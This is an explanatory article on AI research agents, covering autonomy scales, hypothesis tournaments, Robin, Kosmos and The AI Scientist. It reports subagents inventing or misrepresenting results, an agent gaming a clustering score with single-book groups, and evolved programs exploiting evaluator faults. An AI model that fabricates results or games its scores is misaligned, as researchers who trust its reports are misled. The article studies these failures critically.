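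Criticism helps little if the agent responds to it superficially. Kirgis and colleagues gave the agents a reviewer that saw only the finished paper, and it never recommended acceptance in fifteen rounds of revision. The agents added caveats and narrowed their claims but kept the same basic research design. They also gave too much weight to a lenient outside reviewing tool. The automated reviews included many of the objections that human experts later raised, but mixed them with many minor complaints, and the agents treated all of these as about equally serious.

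A scaffold can also divide the work among several agents. One of them, the orchestrator, hands tasks to subagents, each with its own instructions and history. This lets them work in parallel and keeps irrelevant material out of each history, but communication between them can fail. Amazon's team first used a reviewer to describe bugs for another agent to correct. After the reviewer returned malformed messages on 14 consecutive calls, the team replaced it with an agent that rewrites the faulty program directly. On its first use, this agent corrected 14 bugs, one of which would have left seven of eight graphics processors idle for more than ten hours.

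False results can be harder to notice than malformed messages, which cause a visible breakdown. Kirgis and colleagues found five cases in which subagents invented or misrepresented results in readable reports. The orchestrator caught all five, but it had explicit instructions to double-check the subagents' work. Without those instructions, a false result could have entered its history looking like any other observation. When the team repeated one of the two projects with a different base model and scaffold, nearly all of the failures in planning and criticism recurred, so they are unlikely to be specific to one product.

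### Three formal descriptions

A predictive model, a self-driving laboratory and a research agent correspond to three formulas:

Predictive model: y = M*(x)

Self-driving laboratory: next x = arg max (over x in X) of score(x, data so far)

Research agent: aₜ ~ π(· | g, hₜ), with hₜ = (o₁, a₁, o₂, a₂, …, oₜ)

M* is the trained function and X is the fixed set of possible experiments. In the third formula, g is the goal and hₜ is the history of observations o and actions a up to turn t. The policy π assigns a probability to every action the agent could take, and ~ means the agent samples an action from these probabilities. Two runs with the same goal and history can therefore diverge.

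| | Predictive model | Self-driving laboratory | Research agent |
|---|---|---|---|
| What people fix | Inputs, outputs, training data, loss | Set of experiments, quantity to maximise, scoring rule | Goal, tools, permissions, budget |
| What a new result changes | Nothing | Estimates for the experiments in the set | Potentially the plan, the hypotheses and the kinds of experiment under consideration |
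| Use in the 60-condition example | Predicts the yield of a given condition | Chooses one of the 60 conditions | Takes any action its tools allow |

The third formula represents hypotheses and plans as text in the history, not as separate symbols, so the agent can add, reword or abandon them at any turn. Adam also formed hypotheses, but each had to be of the form "gene X encodes enzyme Y".

### An unexpected peak

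In the 60-condition example, condition B gave a disappointing yield of 51 percent, so condition A was the next choice. Suppose A yields 60 percent. Bayesian optimisation would record that number and try another of the 60 conditions.

An agent can look at the whole chromatogram, a chart on which each component of the mixture produces a peak. It sees an extra peak, and a mass measurement indicates that this peak comes from two molecules of the same ingredient joined together. The agent searches the literature and finds that this ingredient tends to react with itself when a lot of it is present at once. It hypothesizes that this side reaction is using up the ingredient. If so, adding the ingredient last, a little at a time, should shrink the peak and raise the yield. The agent repeats condition A with this change and gets a yield of 74 percent.

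No combination of ligand, solvent and temperature describes that experiment. The same side reaction occurred under all 60 conditions because the robot always mixed everything at the start. The optimiser could have found the best of the 60 without detecting this problem.

The chemistry example is invented, but one of the Amazon agents did something comparable. The recommendation system relied on records of which books customers bought together. These records covered only about 17 percent of the catalogue, and the engineers' version left out the rest. While working on an unrelated experiment, the agent noticed the gap and, without being asked, added a way to place a book using its text alone, which multiplied coverage by 5.8. Chandran and colleagues say the agent could notice the gap only because its instructions included statistics about the data.

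The same project gives a rough measure of how much the extra freedom helps. When the agent could change only settings and the model's architecture, its best score was 3.73 percent, just short of the engineers' 3.79. When it could rewrite the whole training program, it reached 4.17 percent, still without help from other agents.

This freedom leaves the search without a boundary. If the reaction mixture has four components, a robot can add them in 24 orders, which turns 60 conditions into 1,440. Varying the speed of addition and the rate of stirring would multiply the number again, and there is no complete list of what could be varied. A chemist who runs all 60 conditions knows which of them is best, subject to measurement error, but nobody can say what fraction of the possibilities an agent has covered after 30 runs.

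A wrong reading also does more damage. If the doubled molecule was already in the bottle as an impurity, the agent would have looked up the wrong problem and tested a remedy for a reaction that never took place. If the yield then rose for some other reason, the history would appear to confirm the wrong reading, and later experiments would build on it. A misread measurement can mislead an optimiser too, but the optimiser's next experiment will still be one of the 60. Li and colleagues recommend that agents keep several explanations of an ambiguous measurement open.

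### Information gain as an ideal

How should an agent choose between testing its remedy and checking the bottle? Wei and colleagues offer a formula for a fully autonomous scientific agent:

π* = arg max (over π) of E[ Σₜ γᵗ I(Hₜ; sₜ₊₁ | sₜ, aₜ) ]

Hₜ is the current set of hypotheses, sₜ is the agent's knowledge and evidence, and aₜ is its action. I is the information gain, or how much the action should reduce uncertainty about the hypotheses. The factor γ, between 0 and 1, gives later gains less weight, and E denotes an average over the ways the project could go. Under the best policy, π*, the agent learns the most on average over the whole project.

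Suppose that, in the example, the side reaction and the impurity are equally likely at first, so the agent starts with one bit of uncertainty. The agent can analyse the ingredient straight from the bottle. Suppose the extra peak appears with probability 0.95 if the impurity is the cause and 0.05 if the side reaction is. Either result raises the probability of one explanation to 0.95 and leaves 0.29 bits of uncertainty, so the information gained from the check, I, is 0.71 bits.

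Changing the order of addition is a less decisive test, because peaks vary somewhat from run to run. If the peak shrinks with probability 0.8 under the side reaction and 0.2 under the impurity, whichever explanation the result favours ends up with a probability of 0.8, and the gain is only 0.28 bits. By this measure the agent should check the bottle first, but the chemist asked for a high yield, and analysing the bottle does not raise it.

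Developers generally train agents to succeed at tasks. Narayanan and colleagues had a model attempt each task many times, kept the attempts whose reward passed a threshold, trained the model to imitate them, and repeated the process. In one environment, success meant answering a multiple-choice question about the scientific literature. With this training, a small open model matched or exceeded much larger models and human experts on several tasks. But when the reward depends only on the final answer, an agent that guesses correctly gets the same reward as one that confirms the answer with a decisive check.

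Chandran and colleagues report that the Amazon agents did not weigh what they might learn from an experiment against the time and computing power it required. The agents treated a 15-hour run on several graphics processors as no more consequential than a 30-minute test.

Training an agent directly on the formula would be hard, because calculating I requires the probability of each possible result under each hypothesis. Adam's logical model could supply predictions for its narrow class of hypotheses, but there is no comparable way to derive them from an open-ended list of sentences. The formula also lets the agent's actions change Hₜ, so an agent could in principle gain information by inventing trivial hypotheses and settling them. Wei and colleagues present information gain as one example of scientific utility. They note that success in research is rare and that a single evaluation can take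 days of laboratory work, which leaves very little feedback for training.

### AlphaEvolve and other mixed cases

Agents often use the older kinds of system as tools. In the 60-condition example, a sensible agent would let a Bayesian optimiser choose among the 60, because its calculations are more reliable than a language model's guesses, and would step in when a result looked odd. It might also call a predictive model to estimate how a molecule binds to a protein. The agent decides when to call these tools and how far to trust them. Adding a language model to a workflow does not by itself make the workflow an agent. If the model only writes a summary after each step of a fixed sequence, its output does not affect what happens next.

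AlphaEvolve, from Google DeepMind, falls between a self-driving laboratory and a research agent. *Adapting AlphaEvolve to Optimize Fully Homomorphic Encryption on TPUs* (2026) describes the steps. A person supplies instructions, a starting program and an evaluator, which is code that scores programs. AlphaEvolve takes earlier programs from a database and asks language models to modify them. The evaluator runs and scores the results, and AlphaEvolve adds the best correct programs to the database. It also keeps the stored programs varied, for instance by evolving several groups separately, so that near-copies of one early success don't dominate the database.

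In *Mathematical exploration and discovery at scale* (2025), AlphaEvolve mostly writes programs that search for mathematical objects, rather than programs that are themselves solutions. The evaluator runs each search program for a set amount of time and scores the best object it finds. The language model, which is expensive to run, only has to design the search, and ordinary computation carries it out.

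AlphaEvolve can write programs that nobody foresaw, as an agent can, but a fixed score determines which ones it keeps, as in a self-driving laboratory. The language model cannot replace a score that measures the wrong thing partway through a run. *Scattering Amplitudes as Programs* (2026) describes a system closer to an agent, in which a coding agent edits, tests and repairs a whole software project before submitting it, but cannot change the evaluator.

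That precaution is necessary because this kind of search will exploit any weakness in the score. *Intentmaking and Sensemaking* (2026), a study of how people work with AlphaEvolve, describes "meaningless progress", such as a program that returns an unexpected type of data and causes the evaluator to award a high score by mistake. Locking the evaluator does not help if its tests are poor. In *Evolving Ranking Functions for Canonical Blow-Ups in Positive Characteristic* (2026), mathematicians used AlphaEvolve's visual displays to detect apparently perfect scores that were due to weak tests or scoring faults.

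The Amazon agents followed AutoResearch, a scheme by the AI researcher Andrej Karpathy that also keeps any change that improves a fixed score. In the second system, the score measured how similar the books in each group were. One agent raised the score by creating more and smaller groups, until many contained a single book and were useless for browsing. The team added other criteria, but none of the 15 runs met all three. Chandran and colleagues report that the agent never evaluated whether the score was the right one or whether the targets were achievable. People recognized the problem from the failed runs and began to design a solution outside the model.

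### Three scales of autonomy

Several groups have tried to express these differences as levels of autonomy. Wei and colleagues use four levels. Level 1 covers predictive models and other specialised tools. At Level 2, people specify a part of the research and an agent completes it. At Level 3, the agent carries out the full research cycle, including forming its own hypotheses. At Level 4, which is still a future prospect, systems would invent new instruments, methods and theoretical frameworks.

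King ranks systems from Level 0 to Level 5 by how much people intervene. A Level 0 system performs explicitly requested calculations, and a Level 1 system performs one bounded scientific task. A Level 2 system joins several tasks, while people repeatedly select, approve or transfer information. A Level 3 system runs a closed loop within a predefined question and set of experiments. A Level 4 system formulates subsidiary questions and runs a research programme in a broad domain. A Level 5 system identifies important problems and creates new concepts by itself.

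Li and colleagues base their scale for molecular agents on the outermost feedback loop that an agent can close without a mandatory human decision:

L = 1 + C_comp + C_phys + C_sci

Each C is 1 if the agent closes the corresponding loop and 0 if it doesn't. C_comp requires that computed evidence changes a later scientific decision. C_phys requires that the agent designs or adapts a physical experiment, runs it and uses the feedback. C_sci requires that it chooses new research questions based on accumulated evidence. An agent must close each loop to qualify for the next, so the result is a level from L1 to L4. Human monitoring or an emergency stop does not lower the level, but requiring human approval does. AutoLabs writes and corrects protocols for laboratory machines, but it stays at L2 because a person has to verify each protocol before the machines run it.

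| System | Wei and colleagues (1–4) | King (0–5) | Li and colleagues (L1–L4) |
|---|---|---|---|
| AlphaFold | 1 | 0 or 1 | L1 |
| Adam | 3, within a narrow domain | 3 | L3 |
| A-Lab | 2 | 3 | L3 |
| Coscientist | 3 | 2 or 3 | L3 |

Wei and colleagues rate Coscientist themselves, and Li and colleagues rate both A-Lab and Coscientist. The other entries apply the published definitions, and some are debatable. AlphaFold's place on King's scale depends on whether predicting a structure is a calculation or a scientific task. Adam formed its own hypotheses, which puts it above Level 2 on Wei and colleagues' scale, but their Level 3 also involves an open-ended search that Adam's fixed model of metabolism did not allow. King describes Coscientist's ability to revise its work as bounded, and Coscientist's level depends on how much people had to select and approve.

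The scales differ most in how they rate A-Lab and Coscientist. Wei and colleagues emphasise how much of the research cycle a system covers. They rank A-Lab lower because people supplied its targets and it formed no hypotheses. King emphasises the closed loop, which A-Lab ran for 17 days. Li and colleagues give both systems the same level, but for different achievements. Coscientist qualified by using feedback within an experiment, such as when it consulted a machine's documentation and repaired an invalid command. A-Lab used the results of one experiment to choose another, which Li and colleagues call "iterative L3". They count only decisions, so A-Lab's rating isn't affected by the fact that people loaded its ingredients.

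None of the 58 papers that Li and colleagues survey reaches L4. *Autonomous scientific discovery* (Guo, Di and colleagues, 2026) has since proposed another framework, which links levels of autonomy to stages of research. A label such as "Level 3" is therefore unclear unless the writer names the scale.

On all three scales, a system's level depends on who makes the decisions, regardless of how good they are. AlphaFold is at or near the bottom of all three but is among the most accurate and widely used systems in science. A-Lab ranks higher but misread many of its diffraction patterns. If a chemist had been required to approve its reading of every pattern, A-Lab would have lost its L3 rating but probably reported fewer false successes. King notes that a Level 3 system may make an important discovery and a Level 5 system may produce trivial or incorrect work. He wants researchers to report capability,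 reliability and scientific significance separately from autonomy.

Li and colleagues suggest two measures to accompany the level. One is the number of mandatory human decisions divided by the number of consequential decisions, so an agent that needs approval for 4 decisions out of 40 scores 0.1. The other is the share of attempts in which the agent closes the loop. Neither measures whether the agent's conclusions are true, so an agent that mistakes an impurity for a side reaction, tests a useless remedy and records the result still counts as having closed the loop without human help.

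## Finding a question and forming a hypothesis

A research goal usually starts out too broad to test. "Find a treatment for macular degeneration" mentions no drug, cells or measurement, so no result could count against it. The hypothesis "Ripasudil makes cells from the back of the eye engulf more particles within three hours" specifies all three, and an experiment could refute it within a day. To turn a goal into a hypothesis like this, an agent searches the literature, extracts findings from papers, combines them into candidate hypotheses, criticises and ranks these, and checks whether somebody has already published them.

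Combining published findings to form a hypothesis is older than language models. King describes how Don Swanson connected two separate bodies of medical literature in 1986. Some papers linked fish oil to blood viscosity, and others linked blood viscosity to Raynaud's syndrome, a disorder of the circulation in the fingers and toes. No publication connected fish oil with Raynaud's directly, so Swanson proposed the connection as a hypothesis. In general, if A affects B and B affects C, then A may affect C.

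The pattern produces far too many hypotheses. If a substance affects 50 things in the body, and each of those is linked to 50 diseases, there are 2,500 chains to consider, and most will be worthless because an effect is too weak or occurs in the wrong tissue. Adam's list was short because it derived hypotheses from logical rules about yeast. A language model can write any hypothesis that fits in a sentence, so most of the work is choosing among them.

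### Co-Scientist and its tournament

Google's Co-Scientist, which is unrelated to the chemistry system Coscientist, is built on the company's Gemini models. A researcher types in a goal, and a supervisor agent breaks it into tasks for other agents. Some of these agents search the literature and propose hypotheses. Google's *4 ways researchers are collaborating with Co-Scientist to solve big problems* describes the rest of the process. One agent acts as a peer reviewer, and another sets the surviving ideas against each other in an "idea tournament". Other agents combine and refine the best ideas, and the new versions enter the tournament. At the end, the system writes a summary for the researcher.

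The tournament works like a chess league. Each hypothesis has an Elo rating R, and a language model compares two hypotheses at a time and picks a winner. The ratings imply a probability that A will beat B:

P(A beats B) = 1 / (1 + 10^((R_B − R_A)/400))

Suppose hypothesis A has a rating of 1,200 and hypothesis B has 1,400. A's chance of winning is 1 / (1 + 10^0.5), or 0.24. If A wins anyway, and the largest possible adjustment is 32 points, A gains 32 × (1 − 0.24) = 24 points and B loses 24. If A loses, as expected, it drops only 8 points. After many comparisons, the hypotheses that the judge tends to prefer rise to the top of the ranking, even though most pairs are never compared.

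Co-Scientist's ratings are based on a language model's judgement of written arguments, whereas chess ratings are based on the results of actual games. Experimental and clinical results do not affect Co-Scientist's ratings. The ratings measure plausibility, which is useful because testing an implausible idea is usually a poor use of a laboratory's time. But a hypothesis can rise in the rankings because an agent has rewritten it more persuasively.

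Google's collaborators tested some of the system's ideas in the laboratory. *The Calibration Turn in AI-Assisted Research* (2026) lists three kinds of application: new uses for existing drugs, new drug targets, and an explanation for a form of antimicrobial resistance. For acute myeloid leukaemia, an aggressive blood cancer, researchers tested the proposed drugs on cells, including combinations meant to have a greater effect than the drugs' separate effects would predict. Some of the drugs inhibited the cancer cells at concentrations relevant to clinical use. For antimicrobial resistance, the system produced an explanation that a research group had already reached in unpublished experiments.

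The leukaemia result supports a narrow claim about certain cells in a dish. *The Calibration Turn in AI-Assisted Research* warns that people can mistake a hypothesis ready to test for a broader discovery unless someone states exactly which claim the evidence covers. Ars Technica's *Two AI-based science assistants succeed with drug-retargeting tasks* (2026) describes the hypotheses from Co-Scientist and Robin, a second system, as largely straightforward proposals that a certain drug will work for a certain disease. Such proposals suit a tournament well because they all answer the same question.

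In all of these projects, people set the goals, steered the system as it worked and carried out the experiments. Google DeepMind (2026) announced in May that individual researchers could use Co-Scientist through an experimental tool called Hypothesis Generation.

### Robin and a drug for the eye

Robin, from the San Francisco nonprofit FutureHouse, also analyses the results of the experiments it proposes. In *Robin*, Ghareeb, Chang and colleagues (2025) prompted the system with the name of a disease, dry age-related macular degeneration, which is the leading cause of irreversible sight loss in developed countries. Robin relies on three other agents. Crow searches the literature and writes short summaries, Falcon does the same but writes long ones, and Finch analyses data.

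Robin began with 151 papers and proposed ten mechanisms that might cause the disease. For each one, Crow wrote a report on how to study it in cells, and a language model compared the reports in pairs. The winning plan concerned the retinal pigment epithelium, a layer of cells at the back of the eye. These cells engulf worn-out material that the light-sensing cells shed, a process called phagocytosis, and do this less well in people with the disease. Robin proposed looking for drugs that increase phagocytosis.

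It then drew on about 400 papers to suggest 30 existing drugs, and Falcon evaluated each of them. Thirty drugs make 435 possible pairs, of which the judge compared 300 chosen at random, so each drug took part in 20 comparisons on average. Robin turned the results into a ranking by giving each drug a strength s that best explains all of its wins and losses:

P(i beats j) = sᵢ / (sᵢ + sⱼ)

A drug with strength 3 should win three quarters of its comparisons with a drug of strength 1. The formula is equivalent to Elo's if strength is 10^(R/400), where R is the Elo rating, but Robin fits all the results at once, so the order of the comparisons doesn't matter.

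The researchers tested the top five candidates in the lab. Robin had suggested feeding the cells fluorescent fragments of light-sensing cells, but the team used beads instead because they were available. They treated the cells with a drug for an hour, added the beads and waited three hours. The beads glow only in the acidic compartment where a cell digests what it has engulfed, so a brighter cell has engulfed more. Finch wrote the code to discard debris, clumps and dead cells from the measurements and compare each drug with a control. One of the five, Y-27632, increased phagocytosis. It blocks ROCK, an enzyme that helps control the cell's internal skeleton.

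Robin used this result in its next proposals. It recommended measuring which genes the cells switch on when treated with Y-27632, and the researchers did so. Finch found a threefold increase in the activity of ABCA1, a gene for a pump that moves fats out of cells. Robin also proposed a new set of drugs, and the team tested ten. The best was ripasudil, another ROCK inhibitor, which doctors in Japan already prescribe for glaucoma.

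Ripasudil increased phagocytosis 7.5-fold in Finch's analysis but 1.75-fold in a human analysis of the same data. Ghareeb and colleagues describe the two methods as similar except for a correction for background light, which was minimal and so doesn't seem to explain a fourfold difference. The comparison between the two ROCK inhibitors is also uneven, because the team used ripasudil at five times the concentration of Y-27632. Ghareeb and colleagues say that a definitive comparison would need other doses and longer incubation. The evidence that ripasudil affects these cells is much better than the evidence for the size of the effect.

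*Demonstrating end-to-end scientific discovery with Robin* (Rodriques, Hinks and colleagues, 2025) somewhat overstates the system's role when it calls the project's intellectual framework "entirely AI-driven". Robin chose the mechanism, the test and the drugs, but the researchers picked the disease, and another language model wrote the judge's instructions from comparisons that experts had made. Finch depends heavily on analysis instructions from specialists, and the cycle stops when a person is satisfied with a drug. Robin also called its tools in nearly the same order every time, so the developers later rewrote it as a fixed sequence of steps. The content still varied, since the results of one round affected the proposals in the next.

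In a 2026 update, Rodriques and colleagues report tests in primary human cells and describe another candidate, KL001, which is supposed to act on the cells' daily rhythm. According to Nature Asia, any of these treatments would still need preclinical tests and clinical trials.

### Kosmos: hypotheses from data

Co-Scientist and Robin start from a disease or a question and look for ideas in papers. Kosmos, from Edison Scientific, is also given a dataset. In *Kosmos*, Mitchener, Yiu and colleagues (2025) describe runs of up to 12 hours in which the system alternates between analysing the data and reading papers. In each cycle it launches up to ten tasks and stores summaries of the results in a shared, structured record, which it uses to plan the next cycle. In an average run, it reads 1,500 papers and executes 42,000 lines of code. At the end, it writes three or four reports, citing a paper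 or an analysis for every statement.

One run concerned the entorhinal cortex, a part of the brain that Alzheimer's disease damages early. The researchers supplied gene activity from the brain cells of mice of different ages and asked why neurons there are vulnerable. Kosmos found that a gene called *Atp10a* was more active in those neurons than in less vulnerable ones, and that its activity fell with age. The gene encodes a flippase, a protein that keeps certain fats on the inner side of the cell membrane. Kosmos then tested whether other flippases made up for the loss, and found that nine of them declined too. It proposed that the fats end up on the outside of the neuron, where they signal immune cells to eat it.

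The first idea about compensation failed, but its failure led to a better hypothesis. An independent dataset showed a weaker version of the same trend. But nobody had observed the fats moving or the immune cells eating these neurons, so the mechanism remains a hypothesis that fits the gene activity.

Mitchener and colleagues also measured how often Kosmos is right. They took 102 statements from three reports and asked experts to check each one through their own analysis or literature search, without seeing the code or papers that Kosmos cited.

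| Type of statement | Share that experts judged correct |
|---|---|
| Result of a data analysis | 85.5% |
| Claim from the literature | 82.1% |
| Synthesis, or interpretation combining the two | 57.9% |
| All statements | 79.4% |

The lowest figure matters most for hypotheses, because a hypothesis is a kind of synthesis, but that figure is also the least certain. The percentages imply that 11 of 19 synthesis statements were correct, and with so small a sample, the true rate could plausibly be anywhere from about 36 to 77 percent. Mitchener and colleagues attribute the errors to Kosmos's tendency to treat statistically significant results as scientifically valuable. A typical Kosmos discovery contains about 25 claims. At the overall error rate, around five of them would be wrong, and a reader can't tell which without checking.

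Collaborators estimated that the findings from an average run would have taken them about six months to produce. The estimate doesn't include the time needed to sort the findings afterwards, which Mitchener and colleagues acknowledge is considerable.

An outside test also had mixed results. In *When AI Does Science*, Nusrat and Nusrat (2025) examined three of Kosmos's hypotheses about radiation biology by comparing the genes it chose with randomly chosen ones. If random genes predict the outcome equally well, the chosen genes provide little evidence for the hypothesis. One hypothesis held up, one was plausible but uncertain, and one was false.

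### New to whom?

A hypothesis can be new to the system that produced it, absent from the published literature, or new to experts in the field. Developers often call all three "novel", although the last is much harder to achieve.

Kosmos has produced a finding that was new only to the system and another that was new to the literature. It found, in data from several species, that the number of connections per neuron follows a log-normal distribution, a skewed curve with a few very large values. A preprint had already reported this. Kosmos did not open the preprint during the run, but its language models might have seen it in training, so Mitchener and colleagues repeated the run with older models and got the same main results. In another run, Kosmos worked out from unpublished data how chemistry changes in the brains of cooled mice. This result was not in the literature at the time, but the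 scientists who had collected the data already knew it.

A third run used data on manufacturing perovskite solar cells. Kosmos mostly reproduced the original team's conclusions, but it also found that a cell's current falls linearly as solvent vapour increases. The original team had not reported this and later confirmed it. The finding is modest, but it is probably the clearest example from the three runs of the experts learning something.

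Ripasudil is harder to classify. Researchers had already suggested ROCK inhibitors for the wet form of macular degeneration and other eye diseases. Ghareeb and colleagues traced Robin's initial choice of Y-27632 to a single earlier paper, which showed that the compound improves phagocytosis in sluggish cells from human donors. They say nobody had proposed ROCK inhibitors for the dry form on these grounds. Critics called the idea obvious in retrospect. Andrew White, one of Robin's developers, replied in The Scientist's *An AI-Powered Scientist Proposes a Treatment for Blindness* that people could debate how obvious it was, but it would help patients in the end.

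The first half of that reply is stronger than the second, which assumes that the drug works in patients. No trial has shown this. Ghareeb and colleagues give the example of dabrafenib, a cancer drug whose action was well understood by 2010. It also protects hearing through the same action, but researchers needed another ten years and a large screening experiment to find this out. A system that had combined the published facts in 2011 would have done something useful without discovering any new ones. The same argument defends Swanson's work on fish oil. Recombining published facts becomes a problem when someone has already published the combination.

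Machine-generated proposals copy existing work more often than the early evaluations suggested. Those studies typically asked experts to rate the novelty of a mixture of human and machine proposals, and gave them no reason to suspect copying. *All That Glitters is Not Novel* instead asked experts to look for it.

For that 2025 paper, experts read 50 documents written by language models, assumed that each was plagiarised, and searched for the source. According to *AgentRxiv* (2025), they found plagiarism in up to 24 percent. Developers had previously presented some of the plagiarised documents as good examples, including work from The AI Scientist, which generates ideas for machine-learning experiments. Plagiarism software and literature search tools were poor at catching such cases because a model can reword an idea completely.

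*AgentRxiv* describes a system in which agents build on each other's papers. Three plagiarism detectors found no plagiarism in the abstracts of the system's best papers, but when the researchers read the papers themselves, they judged the discoveries to be mostly variations on existing algorithms.

Many agents now run a novelty check before they spend money on an idea. The agent searches a database of papers, and a language model judges whether any result is too similar to the idea. *Do AI Scientists Know What's New?* (2026) tests such checks on 380 proposals that look new but are reworded versions of 95 published papers. The original papers were available for the checks to find. Each proposal therefore has a known correct answer, which is valuable because experts often disagree about whether a whole proposal is novel. The test also shows whether a check rejected a proposal because of the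 original paper or an irrelevant one.

The same study proposes judging each claim in a proposal separately, since a proposal may contain both old and new ideas. The researchers tested this method on 100 proposals into which they had inserted an earlier contribution. It kept 91, while the best of seven existing checks kept 76. Rejected proposals would have lost their new part along with the old. Even a perfect check of this kind covers only published work, so it would have passed the finding about cooled mouse brains.

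### Choosing what to test

In each of the three systems, people made decisions both before the search for hypotheses and after it.

| System | What people supplied | What the system chose | What people selected |
|---|---|---|---|
| Co-Scientist | The goal, and guidance along the way | Hypotheses and their ranking | Which hypotheses to test |
| Robin | The disease, expert preferences for the judge, analysis instructions | The mechanism, the type of test, the drugs and their ranking | How many drugs to test, and when to stop |
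| Kosmos | The objective and a cleaned dataset | Analyses, reading and hypotheses | Which findings deserved attention |

The decisions people make before an agent starts work influence its research more than they may seem to. Mitchener and colleagues found that Kosmos's direction depends on how people word the objective, and that preparing the same data differently led to different findings.

Robin uses a language model as a judge to rank hypotheses. On average, 7.25 of the judge's top ten hypotheses were also in the experts' top ten, more than twice what chance would produce. When shown the same pair of hypotheses again, the judge made the same choice 88 percent of the time, compared with 61 percent for the experts. Consistency doesn't show that the choices are good, since a judge that always preferred the longer report would be perfectly consistent. Agreement with experts also doesn't show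 that the judge can predict how cells will respond. Only five of the 30 candidates in the first round were tested in the lab, so it is unknown whether the judge ranked a better drug too low to be tested.

The criteria also put novel ideas at a disadvantage. Ghareeb and colleagues had the judge consider the scientific rationale, the drug's pharmacology and the quality of the supporting literature. If little has been published on an idea, it will tend to do badly on the last criterion, however good it is.

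Mathematics and program search can tolerate a poor ranking of candidates. AlphaEvolve runs every program it generates and keeps the ones that score well, so a bad guess wastes only a little computing time. Fang, Zitnik and colleagues (2026) point out in *Closing the Loop in AI-Driven Biomedical Discovery* that immediate checks of this kind, which take little computing, have allowed such methods to improve bounds on problems that had been open for decades. Biological tests, however, are slow and expensive, and their results are only partly informative.

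An invented example shows how much depends on the ranking. Suppose that 3 of 30 drugs work and a laboratory can test only five. The test detects a working drug 80 percent of the time and wrongly flags a useless one 10 percent of the time. Five drugs picked at random will include 0.5 working ones on average, which yields 0.4 true hits and 0.45 false ones, so more than half of the hits are false. If a good ranking triples the share of working drugs among the five, the averages become 1.2 true hits and 0.35 false ones, and about three quarters of the hits are real. A ranking that merely favours well-argued proposals might not achieve this, and with only five results, the laboratory would struggle to tell which kind of ranking it had.

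## Running computational experiments and writing the paper

An experiment in machine learning is a program that trains or tests a model, so an agent that can write and run code can do every experiment in a study, whereas Robin had to wait for people to treat the cells. This is the main reason developers automated machine learning from end to end before any other field. Lu, Lu and colleagues (2026), in *Towards end-to-end automation of AI research*, chose machine learning for The AI Scientist because experiments in the field usually take place entirely on a computer. *ScienceFlow* (2026) describes machine-learning engineering as the most mature and most heavily benchmarked part of automated research, and lists the lack of a wet lab as an advantage.

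Feedback is also quick. Adam's yeast typically grew for four days, whereas The AI Scientist stops any single experiment after an hour or two. A program that crashes returns an error message, unlike a failed reaction. Repeating an experiment only requires changing the random seed, the number that fixes the chance elements of training. The field also has many public datasets with agreed scores, so an agent can often find an existing result to try to improve on.

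### How The AI Scientist produces a paper

The Tokyo company Sakana AI and several universities developed The AI Scientist. The user names a subfield of machine learning, and a language model writes research ideas, each with a title, a rationale and a plan for experiments. It stores the ideas in an archive, which it uses to propose variations and new directions. In one version of the system, the model also rates each idea from 1 to 10 for interest, novelty and feasibility. The system checks each idea for novelty with up to ten rounds of searching.

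In the simpler of two modes, people give the agent a working program, such as one that trains a small language model on Shakespeare. The agent modifies the program in up to five experiments, one after another, and tries up to four times to fix each crash. In the other mode, the agent writes its own program and explores a tree of variations on it.

Each node of the tree is one experiment, with its plan, code, results and plots. If the code crashes, the scaffold marks the node as buggy. If it runs, the agent plots the results, and a model that can interpret images checks the plots for unclear labels or misleading charts. If it finds any, the node is also marked as buggy. The scaffold then picks several nodes to extend in parallel. Sometimes it picks a buggy node to repair, with a probability set in advance. Otherwise, a language model compares the working nodes' scores, training behaviour and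 plots, and picks the most promising one to improve.

The search has four stages. The agent gets a basic version working, tunes its settings, carries out the main experiments, and runs ablations, which remove or change one component at a time to measure what it contributes. At the end of each stage, a language model selects one node as the starting point for the next. This saves computing time, but a poor early choice affects every later stage.

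In one run, the agent studied how to stop a network from relying on shortcuts. It made a set of handwritten digits in which colour was misleadingly associated with the digit, so a network could guess the digit from its colour without learning its shape. It then tested whether slowing down learning in certain parts of the network made the network less dependent on colour. During the search, the agent fixed a crash, tuned the strength of the slowdown, and added photographs of faces and birds. Its ablations tested details such as how long to wait before applying the slowdown. The agent can also repeat an experiment with different seeds and calculate the mean and standard deviation.

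The agent then fills in a conference template section by section, using its notes and plots. It searches for related papers in 20 rounds and writes a justification for each citation. The image model checks that the figures match their captions. The whole process takes from several hours to more than 15 hours.

### The automated reviewer's errors

In the last phase, a language model, OpenAI's o4-mini, reviews the paper five times under the guidelines of NeurIPS, a leading machine-learning conference. Another call to the model combines the reviews into a decision. Lu and colleagues tested this automated reviewer on papers submitted to ICLR, another leading conference, which publishes its decisions. They compared the results with those of a 2021 experiment in which two NeurIPS committees judged the same submissions.

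| Reviewer | Balanced accuracy | Rejected papers it would accept | Accepted papers it would reject |
|---|---|---|---|
| Human committee, NeurIPS 2021 | 66% | 17% | 52% |
| Automated reviewer, papers from 2017–2024 | 69% | 45% | 17% |
| Automated reviewer, papers from 2025 | 66% | 52% | 17% |

The 2025 papers matter most because they appeared after the model's training data ended. Balanced accuracy is the average of two shares:

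balanced accuracy = ½ × (share of accepted papers it accepts + share of rejected papers it rejects)

For 2025, this is ½ × (0.83 + 0.48), or about 0.66, the same as for the human committee. But the automated reviewer errs mostly by accepting too many papers, and the committee by rejecting too many. Suppose a conference accepts 32 of 100 papers, ICLR's rate in 2025. With the error rates in the table, the automated reviewer would accept 27 of those 32 and another 35 that the conference rejected, so more than half of its acceptances would be wrong by the conference's standard. A second human committee would accept about 27 papers, of which 12 would be wrong. Lu and colleagues acknowledge that the comparison is inexact, because the two conferences had different submissions.

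This reviewer is therefore better suited to comparing large groups of papers than to approving a single one. Lu and colleagues used it mainly for comparison and found that The AI Scientist's papers scored higher with newer base models and with more experiments in the tree. Both trends are plausible, though some of the rise could come from better writing. *Winning Reviews, Losing Discovery?* (2026) cites experiments in which automated reviewers gave fabricated papers scores high enough for acceptance, and others in which rewording a paper without changing the reported content changed its score. It also cites evidence that such reviewers focus more on technical validity and less on novelty than people do.

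Newer automated reviewers agree with conference decisions more often. The reviewer in *AppliedScientist* (2026) matched the decision for 76.2 percent of 650 ICLR papers. For comparison, a program that rejected every paper would have matched the decision for 65 percent of Lu and colleagues' sample from 2017 to 2024. Automated reviewers also overlook some weaknesses that people notice. *Science or Slop?* (2026) measures patterns across a whole paper, such as how its sections refer to one another. These patterns identified AI-generated papers more accurately than automated reviewers that read the full text, and they corresponded more closely to human ratings.

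### Three submissions to a workshop

Lu and colleagues also sought human reviews. With the organisers' consent, they submitted three generated papers to an ICLR 2025 workshop on the limitations of deep learning. The workshop welcomed negative results. The reviewers knew that some of the 43 papers under review were AI-generated, but not which ones.

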